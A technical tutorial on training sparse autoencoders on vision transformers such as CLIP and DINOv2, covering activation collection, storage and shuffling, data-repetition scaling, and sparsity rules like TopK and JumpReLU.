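# Training Sparse Autoencoders on Vision Models at Scale and Labelling Their Features from Top-Activating Images

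## Vision models, their activations and the case for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the activations of a larger one, which are the vectors of numbers the larger model computes as it processes an input. A person can't interpret these vectors by reading them. The autoencoder rewrites each one as a short list of active "features" from a learned dictionary, which in vision work often holds tens of thousands. If training goes well, many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as a texture, a kind of object or a style of picture. In vision models, researchers usually find out what a feature stands for by looking at the images that activate it most strongly.

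People already use vision models to classify photographs, outline objects and estimate depth, and they can measure how well the models do these tasks. Those measurements don't show what the models have learned from the images, which is the gap sparse autoencoders address.

### From image to tokens

Most of this research studies vision transformers. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, which changes the transformer, the standard architecture for language, as little as possible. The model cuts an image into equal square patches, flattens the pixel values of each patch into one long vector, and multiplies that vector by a learned matrix to produce a patch token. It then adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position, because the token otherwise has no information about where the patch came from. The model also places a CLS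 token (short for "class"), which belongs to no patch, in front of the patch tokens. The CLS token gathers information from the other tokens as it passes through the layers, and its final state serves as a summary of the whole image.

One example is DINOv2-B, the base-sized version of Meta's DINOv2 model. Its patches are 14 pixels on a side, according to the model description for Meta's *facebook-dinov2-base-imagenet1k-1-layer*, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches. Each patch starts as 588 pixel values (14 × 14 × 3 colours) and becomes a token of 768 numbers. A CLS token brings the count to 257. The variant that researchers often choose for autoencoder work adds four register tokens, for a total of 261 tokens, or about 200,000 numbers at every layer. This is somewhat more than the image itself contains.

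Registers are a later addition. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed that large, long-trained models store information about the whole image in a few patch tokens from background areas with little detail, and that these tokens then hold less information about their own patches. They added extra tokens with learned starting values, where the model can store that information instead, and discarded them at the output. One register removed the visible artifacts, but they used four in all their main experiments. *ViT-5* (2026), a recent redesign of the architecture, has four by default, though many models still in use, including the original CLIP, have none.

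The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in a base-sized model. Each layer has two steps. Attention lets every token draw information from all the others, and then a small two-layer network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token by itself. If $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for the tokens that enter layer $\ell$, the layer computes

$$z'_\ell = \text{Attention}(\text{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}$$

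$$z_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

where LN is a normalisation that rescales each vector first. The important part is the last term on each line. Neither step replaces the token; each adds its output to what was already there. A token after layer 9 is therefore its starting vector plus everything that nine rounds of attention and MLP have contributed. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and it is a common place to attach an autoencoder.

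### What the models learn from

Two vision transformers with the same architecture can hold quite different information, depending on how they were trained. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained OpenAI's CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Its image encoder and text encoder learn together to give matching pairs similar vectors and mismatched pairs in the batch dissimilar ones. SigLIP, which Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) presented in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, learns from the same kind of data but replaces the comparison across the batch with a separate yes-or-no decision about whether each image and text match. DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) presented in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, uses neither text nor labels. The two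 networks in DINO are given different crops of the same image, and the "student" learns to match the output of the "teacher", whose weights are a slow-moving average of the student's.

*DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) added a second task, in which the student receives an image with some patches masked out and is trained to match the teacher's output at those patches. The training set was 142 million curated images. The smaller DINOv2 models are distilled, meaning that they were trained to match the outputs of the largest one, which has 1.1 billion parameters. *DINOv3* (2025) scaled up the data and model again and added a technique to stop the patch-level maps from degrading over long training.

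Two differences in training matter when interpreting features. First, CLIP and SigLIP learn from text, which encourages them to group images that look different but have similar captions. The DINO family trains without text, so it lacks this pressure. Second, CLIP's loss applies to one vector per image, so its patch tokens have no target of their own, whereas DINOv2's second task trains patch tokens directly.

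### Why single neurons are hard to read

Studying a model one unit at a time makes more sense in the MLP than in the residual stream. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that one could transform the residual stream's coordinates with an invertible matrix, reverse the transformation in the weights that follow, and have the same model. The 768 individual coordinates therefore have no special status. The MLP's units do, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately. These units are called neurons, and a base-sized model has 3,072 of them per layer.

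Some neurons are easy to interpret. InceptionV1, an older image classifier, has neurons in its early layers that detect curves and do little else. It also has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) uses as an example of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things. The activity of such a neuron alone doesn't show which of those things is in the image. Researchers disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are.

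The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $n$. A model could therefore represent each feature with its own direction and fit in far more features than it has neurons. These features would interfere with one another, because an active feature also registers faintly along every direction not quite perpendicular to its own. If most features are absent from most images, few are active together and the interference stays tolerable.

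Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks trained on synthetic data. In one experiment, a network had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength shows up at about 0.3 on each neighbour. The network can partly filter out this error.

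Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, each of which requires a different prediction. If the neuron activates only for the first input, the average loss is about 0.8. If it activates for the first and second, the loss falls to about 0.7. Training therefore pushes the neuron towards responding to two inputs, even though the example involves no superposition. Their argument is about language models trained with cross-entropy loss, but CLIP and DINO also train with cross-entropy, so it may well apply to them.

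### The linear representation hypothesis

If features are directions and there are more of them than neurons, the task is to find the directions. The assumption behind the search is the linear representation hypothesis. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, give it a precise form. An activation $a$, a vector of $d$ numbers, satisfies the hypothesis if

$$a = zD$$

where $D$ is a dictionary of $c$ directions, each of length 1, and $z$ is a list of $c$ coefficients that records how strongly each direction is present. Three conditions apply:

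- The dictionary is overcomplete: it has many more directions than the activation has dimensions ($c \gg d$).
- The directions are nearly orthogonal: the overlap between any two of them, $|D_i \cdot D_j|$, stays below a small number $\varepsilon$.
- The use of the dictionary is sparse: at most $k$ of the $c$ coefficients differ from zero, with $k$ far smaller than $c$.

Fel and colleagues trained an autoencoder on DINOv2-B with $d = 768$, $c = 32{,}000$ and $k = 8$. Its dictionary has about 42 directions for every dimension, and it represents each token with roughly eight of them. It reproduces more than 88% of the variation in the activations. This score shows that sparse combinations approximate the activations well, but it does not establish the second condition. They also report signs that the hypothesis is incomplete.

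"Linear" here refers only to the claim that features combine by addition once the network has computed them. Computing a feature's strength from the pixels can be as complicated as the network allows. A linear format suits a neural network because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction with a single weighted sum.

### Sparse autoencoders and top images

A sparse autoencoder is a practical way to look for such a dictionary. Its encoder takes in an activation and computes a strength for every feature, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts so that the sum comes close to the original activation while only a few features are active at once. The concepts don't have to be chosen in advance, as they do in older techniques that search a model for a concept such as "striped". Sparse autoencoders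 also differ from heat maps, which show where in an image a model is sensitive but not what it has detected there.

The drawback is that the features have no labels. Training produces numbered features, each with a direction in a space with too many dimensions to picture. To work out what a feature means, a researcher runs a large set of images through the vision model and the autoencoder, records how strongly the feature activates on each image, and sorts the images by activation. Those with the highest activations are the feature's top images.

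In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) describe a feature in their CLIP dictionary, number 6,909, that responds to the cityscape of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the wave-patterned pavement of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The pictures that activate it have little colour or shape in common, and "Brazil" is the plainest description that covers them. The team searched a DINOv2 dictionary of the same size (24,576 features) for a counterpart and found a feature that activates on the Brazilian pictures. But its top images from the whole of ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, were of lamps, suggesting a different meaning from the few hand-picked Brazilian photographs.

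Stevens and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that CLIP learned about countries from captions. That fits the training objectives, but the comparison relies on visual inspection and on particular dictionaries. A dictionary can lack a concept that the model represents.

### From sparse coding to vision autoencoders

Sparse coding began as a model of how the brain represents images. Olshausen and Field had found that a code for natural images in which few elements are active at a time can account for the response patterns of simple cells in the primary visual cortex, which respond to small, oriented patches of contrast. Their 1997 paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, extended this work to codes with more elements than the input has dimensions, a property the linear representation hypothesis also requires. Modern sparse autoencoders apply the same principle to the activations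 of a trained vision network instead of to pixels.

Sparse autoencoders were applied to language models before vision models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained them on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They chose autoencoders over more powerful dictionary learning methods partly because autoencoders can handle very large datasets, and partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover features the model itself cannot use. For a decomposition to be useful, they argued, people should be able to describe when each feature is active and what changing it does downstream, and the features together should account for a good share of what the layer does. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues applied the method to much larger language models.

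Work on vision models followed the same year. In *Discover-then-Name* (2024), Rao, Mahajan and colleagues trained an autoencoder on CLIP, named its features automatically and built classifiers from the named concepts. Other early attempts got readable features from about a million ImageNet images, which surprised people used to the far larger training sets of language work. In 2025, Stevens and colleagues compared CLIP with DINOv2 and altered features inside the models to see whether predictions changed. That year, Fel and colleagues also used their 32,000-feature dictionary to trace which features classification, segmentation and depth estimation each use.

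By 2026 researchers were using sparse autoencoders trained on vision models as components in other work. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) uses one to describe body traits in pictures of organisms, and *SPG* (2026) trains one on patch tokens to find anomalies in images without examples from the target task. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) studies how features develop while the vision model is being trained. Scrutiny of the method has grown along with its use, and the question in the subtitle of *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), "How Interpretable Are Vision SAEs?", remains open.

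## Collecting activations from millions of images

Before training an autoencoder, a researcher has to choose a layer of the vision model, the tokens to keep from each image, and the images themselves. These choices limit what the features can represent, because the autoencoder learns only from the activations it receives. They also determine the size of the dataset, which can run to several terabytes.

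### Which layer

*VisualScratchpad* (2026) trained autoencoders on the patch tokens of six of the 24 layers in a large CLIP model. Features from the early layers responded to colour, position and simple texture, those from the middle layers to objects, and those from the late layers to whole scenes. Its case studies used layer 18 because the goal was to find object concepts. Many other groups use the second-to-last layer, but a slightly earlier one may work better. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, which publicly released eight autoencoders for different layers of a similar CLIP model, ran an automated interpretability test on every layer it covered. Layer 20 scored best, ahead of the more usual layer 22, though the paper describes this result as preliminary.

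The CLS token needs more care because it starts as the same learned vector for every image and can differ between images only after attention has brought in information from the patches. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder on the CLS token at each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model and found little feature activity in the early layers. They conclude in the supplement that the early CLS activations "contain no information". Taken literally, this is probably too strong. They infer it from the autoencoders' statistics, and attention can bring patch information into the CLS token from the first layer on, so the autoencoders may have missed small differences between images.

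*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on the CLS token of another vision transformer after layers 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. The share of features that ever activated was 0.07%, 0.15%, 0.79%, 11.3% and 14.1%, respectively. At layer 3, that is about 17 features, 16 of which were active on an average image. The autoencoder used almost the same features for almost every image, yet it reproduced the activations nearly perfectly. A high reconstruction score at an early layer is therefore not evidence that the dictionary contains features worth labelling.

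The features in DINOv2's later layers are much richer. At layer 24, most of the features that Olson and colleagues found responded either to a single ImageNet class or to many unrelated ones. At layer 36, 90 features each responded to a set of classes that made up an entire broader category in WordNet, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. WordNet is the tree of nouns from which ImageNet takes its classes.

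CLIP shows a similar change at about half its depth. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) trained autoencoders at every layer of a 12-layer CLIP model, and the CLS token went from few active features to many around layers 6 and 7. Patch tokens had 300 to 700 active features each, even at the first layer, so they are the better choice for studying early layers.

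### Which tokens

A CLS token gives one vector per image, so its features describe the whole image. They may represent a scene, a species or a style, but they can't show where in the image the evidence is. Each patch activation belongs to a known square of the image, so patch features can be used to locate the evidence, but a patch feature often represents only part of what a person would name, such as a wing bar instead of a kind of bird.

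In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) trained one autoencoder with 16,384 features on patch tokens from DINOv3's second-to-last layer, and a separate one with 4,096 features on CLS tokens from its last layer. They then used gradients to find which patch features each CLS feature depends on. For SigLIP 2, they could train only the patch autoencoder because the model has no conventional CLS token.

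One can also train a single dictionary on every token. Only one in 261 training vectors is then a CLS token, so the dictionary mostly reflects the patches. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, an autoencoder trained only on CLS tokens explained 99.3% of the variance, compared with 94.8% for one trained on all tokens, but the CLS-only autoencoder had more features that never activated. Training on all tokens also includes the abnormal patch tokens that the model uses to store global information.

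A third option is to keep a few random tokens from each image. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) used CLS tokens for most of their work on CLIP, but trained on two random tokens per image for experiments that altered every token inside the model. Across ImageNet, this yields about 2.6 million vectors. Keeping all 261 tokens per image would yield that many from fewer than 10,000 images, so sampling two tokens covers 130 times as many images for the same dataset size.

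It is also common to use more tokens per image and fewer images. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) trains its autoencoders for Gemma 4, a model that handles both text and images, on all 280 tokens from each image, but uses only 50,000 images to keep the dataset manageable.

Tokens also differ by position. Joseph and colleagues found more active features on patches near the centre of the image than near the edge, at every layer. In the CLIP suite, outer patches were also easier to reconstruct throughout training, presumably because photographers put their subject in the middle. If all positions are sampled equally, much of the sample is therefore background such as sky, walls and grass.

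### Which images, and how many

The usual dataset is ImageNet, which most researchers already have on disk. Its training set has 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Joseph and colleagues used it to train their general-purpose autoencoders, which were meant to capture as many of the model's features as possible. They also trained separate autoencoders on CelebA (celebrity faces) and Waterbirds (birds on land or water backgrounds) to get features for those tasks. Gu and colleagues did the same with collections of birds and cars, whose categories differ more subtly than ImageNet's.

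The CLIP suite is the main example of training on a larger and less tidy set. Its developers drew 4.5 million images from LAION-2B, a collection of captioned images from the web. They kept all 257 tokens per image and trained each of the eight autoencoders on 1.2 billion tokens, with 65,536 features and 32 of them active per token. The vision model was also trained on LAION-2B, so the autoencoders were trained on the same kind of images. ImageNet does not match CLIP's training data in this way, and it may contain few examples of concepts that CLIP learned from web pages, such as logos or screenshots.

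A simple probability shows what the number of images means for rare concepts. If a concept appears in a share $p$ of all samples, and the samples are independent, then a set of $U$ samples misses it completely with probability

$$(1-p)^U$$

If one image in a million shows the concept, ImageNet has no example of it with probability $(1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}280{,}000} \approx 0.28$. That probability is about 0.01 for the 4.5 million LAION images and 0.95 for a training set of 50,000. These figures understate the problem, because one image is unlikely to be enough to learn a direction from, and ImageNet has at most one with probability of about 0.63. ImageNet is also not a random sample, because its makers chose the classes. Some rare things, such as particular dog breeds, are common in it, while many ordinary things have no class.

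The $U$ in this formula has to count images, not patches, because patches from the same image are not independent samples. If the concept covers 20 of the 261 tokens in each image that shows it, those 20 tokens are sampled together or not at all, so the chance of missing the concept is still 0.28. Treating all of ImageNet's 334 million tokens as independent would wrongly put that chance below one in a hundred billion.

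### Storing activations or recomputing them

The size of the dataset follows from a short multiplication. With DINOv2-B and its four registers, ImageNet gives

$$1.28 \text{ million images} \times 261 \text{ tokens} \approx 334 \text{ million vectors}$$

Each vector has 768 numbers of 2 bytes, or 1,536 bytes, so one layer takes about 513 GB. All 12 layers take about 6.2 TB, and storing 4 bytes per number doubles both figures. The CLS tokens alone take 2 GB per layer. The LAION images produce about 1.16 billion vectors of 1,024 numbers, or 2.4 TB per layer.

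A researcher can write these vectors to disk once and read them back during training, or run the vision model alongside the autoencoder and discard each vector after use. Storing them is worthwhile when training goes over the same vectors repeatedly, or when several autoencoders share them. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes a library that supports both modes for training a relative of sparse autoencoders on language models. It reports that stored activations were much more efficient once training reused them, but the caches typically took up several terabytes, so they had to be compressed.

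Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, give a formula for the saving in computation. Let $U$ be the number of stored vectors and $N$ the number of vectors the autoencoder processes in training, counting repeats. Let $C_{gen}$ be the cost of generating one vector and $C_{SAE}$ the cost of one training update on it. Streaming then costs more than caching by a factor of

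$$\frac{N\,(C_{gen} + C_{SAE})}{U\,C_{gen} + N\,C_{SAE}}$$

If a run goes over its data 50 times and generating a vector takes as much compute as training on it, streaming takes about twice as much compute as caching. If generating takes ten times as much compute as training, streaming takes about nine times as much as caching. With a single pass, caching saves no compute. The formula leaves out the time spent reading from disk. A vision transformer has to process the whole image to produce any of its later-layer tokens, so if only the CLS token is kept, each stored vector takes a lot of compute to generate and very little space to store. Caching is nearly always the right choice in that case.

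Reading speed is the main practical difficulty. The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University maintains saev, a package for training autoencoders on vision models, which stores activations in files of about 10 GiB. OSU NLP Group's *Module saev.data* (2025), the documentation for part of the package, reports that the disks on the developers' supercomputer delivered about 800 MB per second when read in sequence, but only 22 MB per second when read at random positions. At those speeds, one pass over the 513 GB would take 11 minutes in sequence or six and a half hours at random. The developers' software was slower than the disks, loading about 500 vectors per second when it fetched them at random and about 4,500 when it read mostly in sequence. Even at the faster rate, loading 334 million vectors would take 21 hours.

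Storing fewer bits per number would save space and improve speed, but the saev package always writes 4-byte numbers, according to OSU NLP Group's *saev Sharded Activation File Protocol*. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, measured how compression affects the features, using two language models. He trained one autoencoder on 4-byte activations of GPT-2 and another on a compressed copy, with everything else identical, and counted how many features from the first had a close match in the second. Rounding to 2 bytes kept 60.6% of them. This loss is less severe than it looks, because changing just one number in a million by the smallest possible amount kept only 70.5%, and retraining on the original data with a different random seed kept 23.0%.

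So the 2-byte format in the storage estimate above loses only slightly more features than a trivial disturbance would. Half a byte per number is riskier. With one scale for each vector, it kept 15.6% of the features, fewer than a change of seed did. A few numbers in each vector are far larger than the rest, so most of the steps in a shared scale are used up covering their range. When Yeung rescaled each coordinate to a common mean and spread before compressing, the figure rose to 38.0% with files of the same size. At half a byte per number, an ImageNet layer would fit in about 130 GB. It is not yet known whether vision activations tolerate this compression as well, particularly in models where a few patch tokens have abnormally large values.

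### Why the vectors need shuffling

Patches from one image resemble each other because they share its lighting, colours and subject, and a large object covers many of them. Attention increases the resemblance at every layer, and by the late layers the activation for a patch of sky above a harbour may contain information about the boats.

Each training batch moves the autoencoder's weights a small step towards reconstructing the vectors in that batch. If a batch holds 8,000 vectors in the order the vision model produced them, they come from only 31 images, and features for anything absent from those images get no useful signal. Drawing the 8,000 vectors at random from all of ImageNet gives a batch from almost 8,000 different images, so the step is a much better estimate of what would help on the whole dataset. Gu and colleagues shuffled their patch activations for this reason, to reduce the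 correlations that come from location.

A perfect shuffle needs either the whole dataset in memory or random reads from disk, which are slow. The usual compromise is to fill a buffer with vectors from many images, shuffle them, draw batches and refill the buffer. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a language-model project, uses a buffer of one million tokens and reports reasonably uniform mixing without storing the full dataset. For DINOv2-B, a million tokens take up 1.5 GB and come from about 3,800 images, so a batch of 8,000 would hold roughly two tokens from each image, far fewer than the 261 it would hold without shuffling. Most machines have room for a larger buffer.

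The order of the images also matters. ImageNet's files sit in one folder per class, with about 1,300 photographs in each. A program that reads them in order would fill that buffer with only three classes, and mixing inside the buffer would not add any others. Shuffling the list of files before running the vision model avoids this. After training, the original order is useful again because finding a feature's top images means going through the dataset image by image, and saev has a separate loader for that.

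### New vectors and repeated ones

Published training sizes are easy to misread because they usually count every vector the optimiser processes, including repeats. In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of autoencoder on DINOv2, including their own design based on matching pursuit, which picks features one after another. Each run used about 16.9 billion tokens, according to the calculation in their appendix; the main text gives 25 billion, which doesn't fit the stated settings. The appendix figure is 14 times that of the CLIP suite, but each run went through ImageNet 50 times, while the CLIP suite went through its data about once. The CLIP suite therefore had more than three times as many different vectors.

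The same sum for other runs shows how widely practice varies. The number of passes is presentations divided by unique vectors.

| Run | Tokens per image | Unique vectors | Presentations | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues, DINOv2 | all 261 | 334 million | 16.9 billion | 50 |
| *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, CLIP | all 257 | 1.16 billion | 1.2 billion | 1 |
| Gu and colleagues, DINOv3 on ImageNet | 256 patches | 328 million available | 100 million | 0.3 |
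| *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Gemma 4 | 280 patches | 14 million | 140 million | 10 |
| Pach and colleagues, CLIP | CLS only | 1.28 million | 410 million | 320 |
| Olson and colleagues, DINOv2 | CLS only | 1.28 million | 3.8 million | 3 |

Koriagin and colleagues measured how much repeating activation vectors harms autoencoder training. They trained autoencoders on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, using web text. They used four dictionary sizes, from 16,000 to 128,000 features, with an average of 32 active per token, and three training budgets of 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion vectors, counting repeats. For each combination of size and budget, they varied the number of unique vectors in eight steps, from all new vectors to 1/128 as many, each shown 128 times. This made 96 runs. They scored each by the variance it explained on a million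 tokens that no run had trained on.

In every combination, the score rose quickly as the number of unique vectors grew, then levelled off. At the smallest budget, the 16,000-feature dictionary explained 58.0% of the variance with 1 million unique vectors and 63.9% with 128 million. The researchers called a run saturated if its score was within 0.005 of the best for its combination. Because they tested only certain sizes, they give the saturation point as an interval from the smallest saturated size to the next larger size tested. The table shows these intervals, with the storage saving at the lower end of each interval in brackets.

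| Dictionary | 128 million presentations | 640 million | 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 8–16 million (16×) | 20–40 million (32×) | 20–40 million (64×) |
| 32,000 | 16–32 million (8×) | 40–80 million (16×) | 40–80 million (32×) |
| 64,000 | 16–32 million (8×) | 80–160 million (8×) | 80–160 million (16×) |
| 128,000 | 16–32 million (8×) | 80–160 million (8×) | 160–320 million (8×) |

At the largest budget, doubling the dictionary doubles the number of unique vectors it needs. For all but the largest dictionary, doubling the budget from 640 million to 1.28 billion didn't change that number, so the extra training can consist entirely of repeats, and the saving grows with the budget. In the best case, 153 GiB of stored activations were enough, compared with 9.5 TiB without repeats. The reported saving of 8 to 64 times uses the lower end of each interval, and at the upper end the saving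 is half as large. The saving also depends on the tolerance. With a limit of 0.0025 instead of 0.005, three of the four dictionaries needed at least twice as many unique vectors at the middle budget, though a finer grid might have shown the saving shrinking by a different amount.

The levelling-off also appeared at other layers of Llama, in three sizes of another language model, with other sparsity rules, and on mathematical text and Python code. Automated interpretability scores stayed high throughout, but the two larger dictionaries tested needed 160 million unique vectors to come close to their best scores, more than they needed for variance explained. Each of the 96 runs used a single random seed, so small differences between them may be noise.

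To summarise the results, Koriagin and colleagues convert repeated data into an equivalent amount of new data. If $R = N/U - 1$ is the number of repeats after the first pass, the effective count is

$$N_{eff} = U\left[1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right]$$

The formula assumes that the value of each further repeat decays exponentially, at a rate set by $R^*$. When $R$ is much smaller than $R^*$, a repeat is almost as good as new data and $N_{eff} \approx N$. When $R$ is much larger, the count approaches a ceiling of $U(1 + R^*)$ and further passes add almost nothing. They fitted $R^* = 103.3 \times D^{-0.526}$, where $D$ is the dictionary size. The numbers work out if $D$ is in thousands, which gives an $R^*$ of about 24 for 16,000 features and 8 for 128,000. Large dictionaries get less out of repetition. Variance explained then follows

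$$EV = 0.760 - 0.328\,D^{-0.486} - 0.440\,N_{eff}^{-0.477}$$

with $N_{eff}$ in millions. The second term is the penalty for a small dictionary and the third the penalty for limited data.

For the DINOv2 runs of Costa and colleagues, which used 19,200 features and 50 passes, these formulas give rough estimates of 22 for $R^*$ and 20 for the equivalent number of passes of new data. They predict that repeating the data reduces variance explained by only about 0.002, because 334 million unique vectors are already far beyond the saturation point for a dictionary of that size. The CLS-only runs have just 1.28 million unique vectors, well below every interval in the table, and replaying them 320 times can't make up for the shortage.

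These are extrapolations, since Koriagin and colleagues tested only language models. They point out that tokens in a text are correlated, but the patches of a photograph may well be more so. If they are, a given number of patch vectors would contain less variety than the same number of text vectors, and the saturation points for vision could be higher. CLS tokens each come from a different image, so their saturation points could instead be lower.

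The correlation also affects which vectors to store. If there is room for 20 million vectors (31 GB), the lower end of the interval for 16,000 features, keeping all 261 tokens per image fills the space after about 77,000 images. The probability of missing the one-in-a-million concept is then 0.93. Keeping 16 random tokens from each of ImageNet's 1.28 million images takes the same space and lowers this probability to about 0.4, if the concept covers 20 tokens wherever it appears. However, it requires running the vision model on 17 times as many images.

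## The autoencoder and its sparsity rules

A sparse autoencoder consists of two matrices with a sparsity rule between them that sets most feature strengths to zero. Published autoencoders differ mainly in this rule, which affects how many features a token can use, how accurate their strengths are and how many features never activate.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $a$ be an activation, written as a row of $d$ numbers, and let $c$ be the width. The encoder first computes one number per feature, the pre-activation:

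$$p = (a - b)W + b_{enc}$$

Here $b$ is a vector of $d$ numbers that stands for a typical activation, $W$ is a matrix with $d$ rows and $c$ columns, and $b_{enc}$ holds one offset per feature. Each column of $W$ works as a detector: the further the centred activation extends along it, the higher the pre-activation. The sparsity rule $\sigma$ turns pre-activations into strengths, and the decoder adds up the feature directions:

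$$z = \sigma(p), \qquad \hat{a} = zD + b$$

The dictionary $D$ has one direction per row, and $\hat{a}$ is the reconstruction. Archetypal dictionaries restrict the directions further so that separate training runs produce more similar dictionaries. For DINOv2-B and 32,000 features, $W$ and $D$ together contain 49 million weights, more than half as many as the vision model.

Training minimises the loss

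$$L = \|a - \hat{a}\|^2 + \lambda S(z) + \alpha L_{aux}$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, $S(z)$, has weight $\lambda$ and penalizes using features, though some sparsity rules omit it. $L_{aux}$, with weight $\alpha$, is an optional term for reviving dead features.

A training step runs in this order:

1. Load a batch of shuffled activations, subtract the dataset mean and rescale. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, scale their vectors to an average length of $\sqrt{d}$, which lets the same settings carry over between models of different sizes.
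2. Compute the pre-activations.
3. Apply the sparsity rule.
4. Decode, and compute the loss over the batch.
5. Work backwards through the autoencoder to get the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the loss. The vision model stays frozen.
6. Move every weight a small step against its gradient. Nearly everyone uses the Adam optimiser or a close relative.
7. Rescale each direction in $D$ to length 1.

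Without the last step, training could halve all the strengths and double the lengths of the directions, which would halve a penalty on strength without changing the reconstruction. As a side effect of step 5, a feature with strength zero gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, because it contributed nothing to the reconstruction.

### ReLU with an L1 penalty

The oldest of the current rules sets negative pre-activations to zero and charges for the sum of what remains:

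$$z_i = \max(0, p_i), \qquad S(z) = \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first function is the ReLU and the sum is the L1 norm. The number of active features can differ from token to token, so a crowded patch can use more of them than a patch of sky. The penalty, however, charges for strength as well as for use, and this biases the strengths downwards. Take a feature whose direction is perpendicular to the other active ones and whose correct strength is $s$. The part of the loss that depends on it is $(s - z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at

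$$z = s - \lambda/2$$

or at zero if $s$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a strength of 3.0 becomes 2.8, a strength of 0.4 becomes 0.2, and a strength of 0.1 disappears. Researchers call this shrinkage. It removes the largest share from weak features, so an autoencoder may miss faint but real content.

Another inconvenience is that $\lambda$ controls sparsity only indirectly, so a researcher who wants 20 active features has to find the right $\lambda$ by trial or adjust it during training. Costa and colleagues, in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, raise $\lambda$ whenever a batch uses more features than the target.

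### TopK and BatchTopK

TopK fixes the count directly. It keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations of each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} \max(0, p_i) & \text{if } p_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

TopK needs no penalty, so it causes no shrinkage. Its weakness is that every token gets the same $k$, regardless of its content. The decoder also adapts to sums of about $k$ features, and Costa and colleagues found that reconstruction error could rise when TopK autoencoders used more features after training than during it.

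BatchTopK keeps the $B \times k$ largest pre-activations across a batch of $B$ tokens, so $k$ is the average number kept per token rather than a fixed number. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule with $k = 12$ to break CLIP's patch tokens into named concepts for classification, segmentation and captioning.

Pooling makes a token's features depend on which other tokens share its batch. After training, the same image should always give the same result, so Wittenmayer and colleagues estimate the cut-off that BatchTopK applied during training and use it as a fixed threshold.

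The effect of $k$ on reconstruction depends on the model and the tokens. Pach and colleagues trained autoencoders on CLIP's final image vectors that explained 31.3% of the variance with $k = 1$, 66.8% with $k = 20$ and 74.9% with $k = 50$. They chose $k = 20$ because sparser codes gave more monosemantic features but explained much less of the variance.

### JumpReLU

JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$, which training adjusts:

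$$z_i = \begin{cases} p_i & \text{if } p_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This rule sets weak activations to zero and leaves strong ones unchanged, so it causes no shrinkage as long as the penalty counts active features instead of adding up their strengths. The number of active features can vary between tokens, and which features are active for a token doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. Researchers called the same operation hard thresholding in older work on sparse coding.

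The thresholds are hard to train. A tiny change in $\theta_i$ usually has no effect, but occasionally it switches a feature on or off. The exact gradient for the threshold is therefore zero almost everywhere, so training has to use a smoothed version, which adds another setting to tune.

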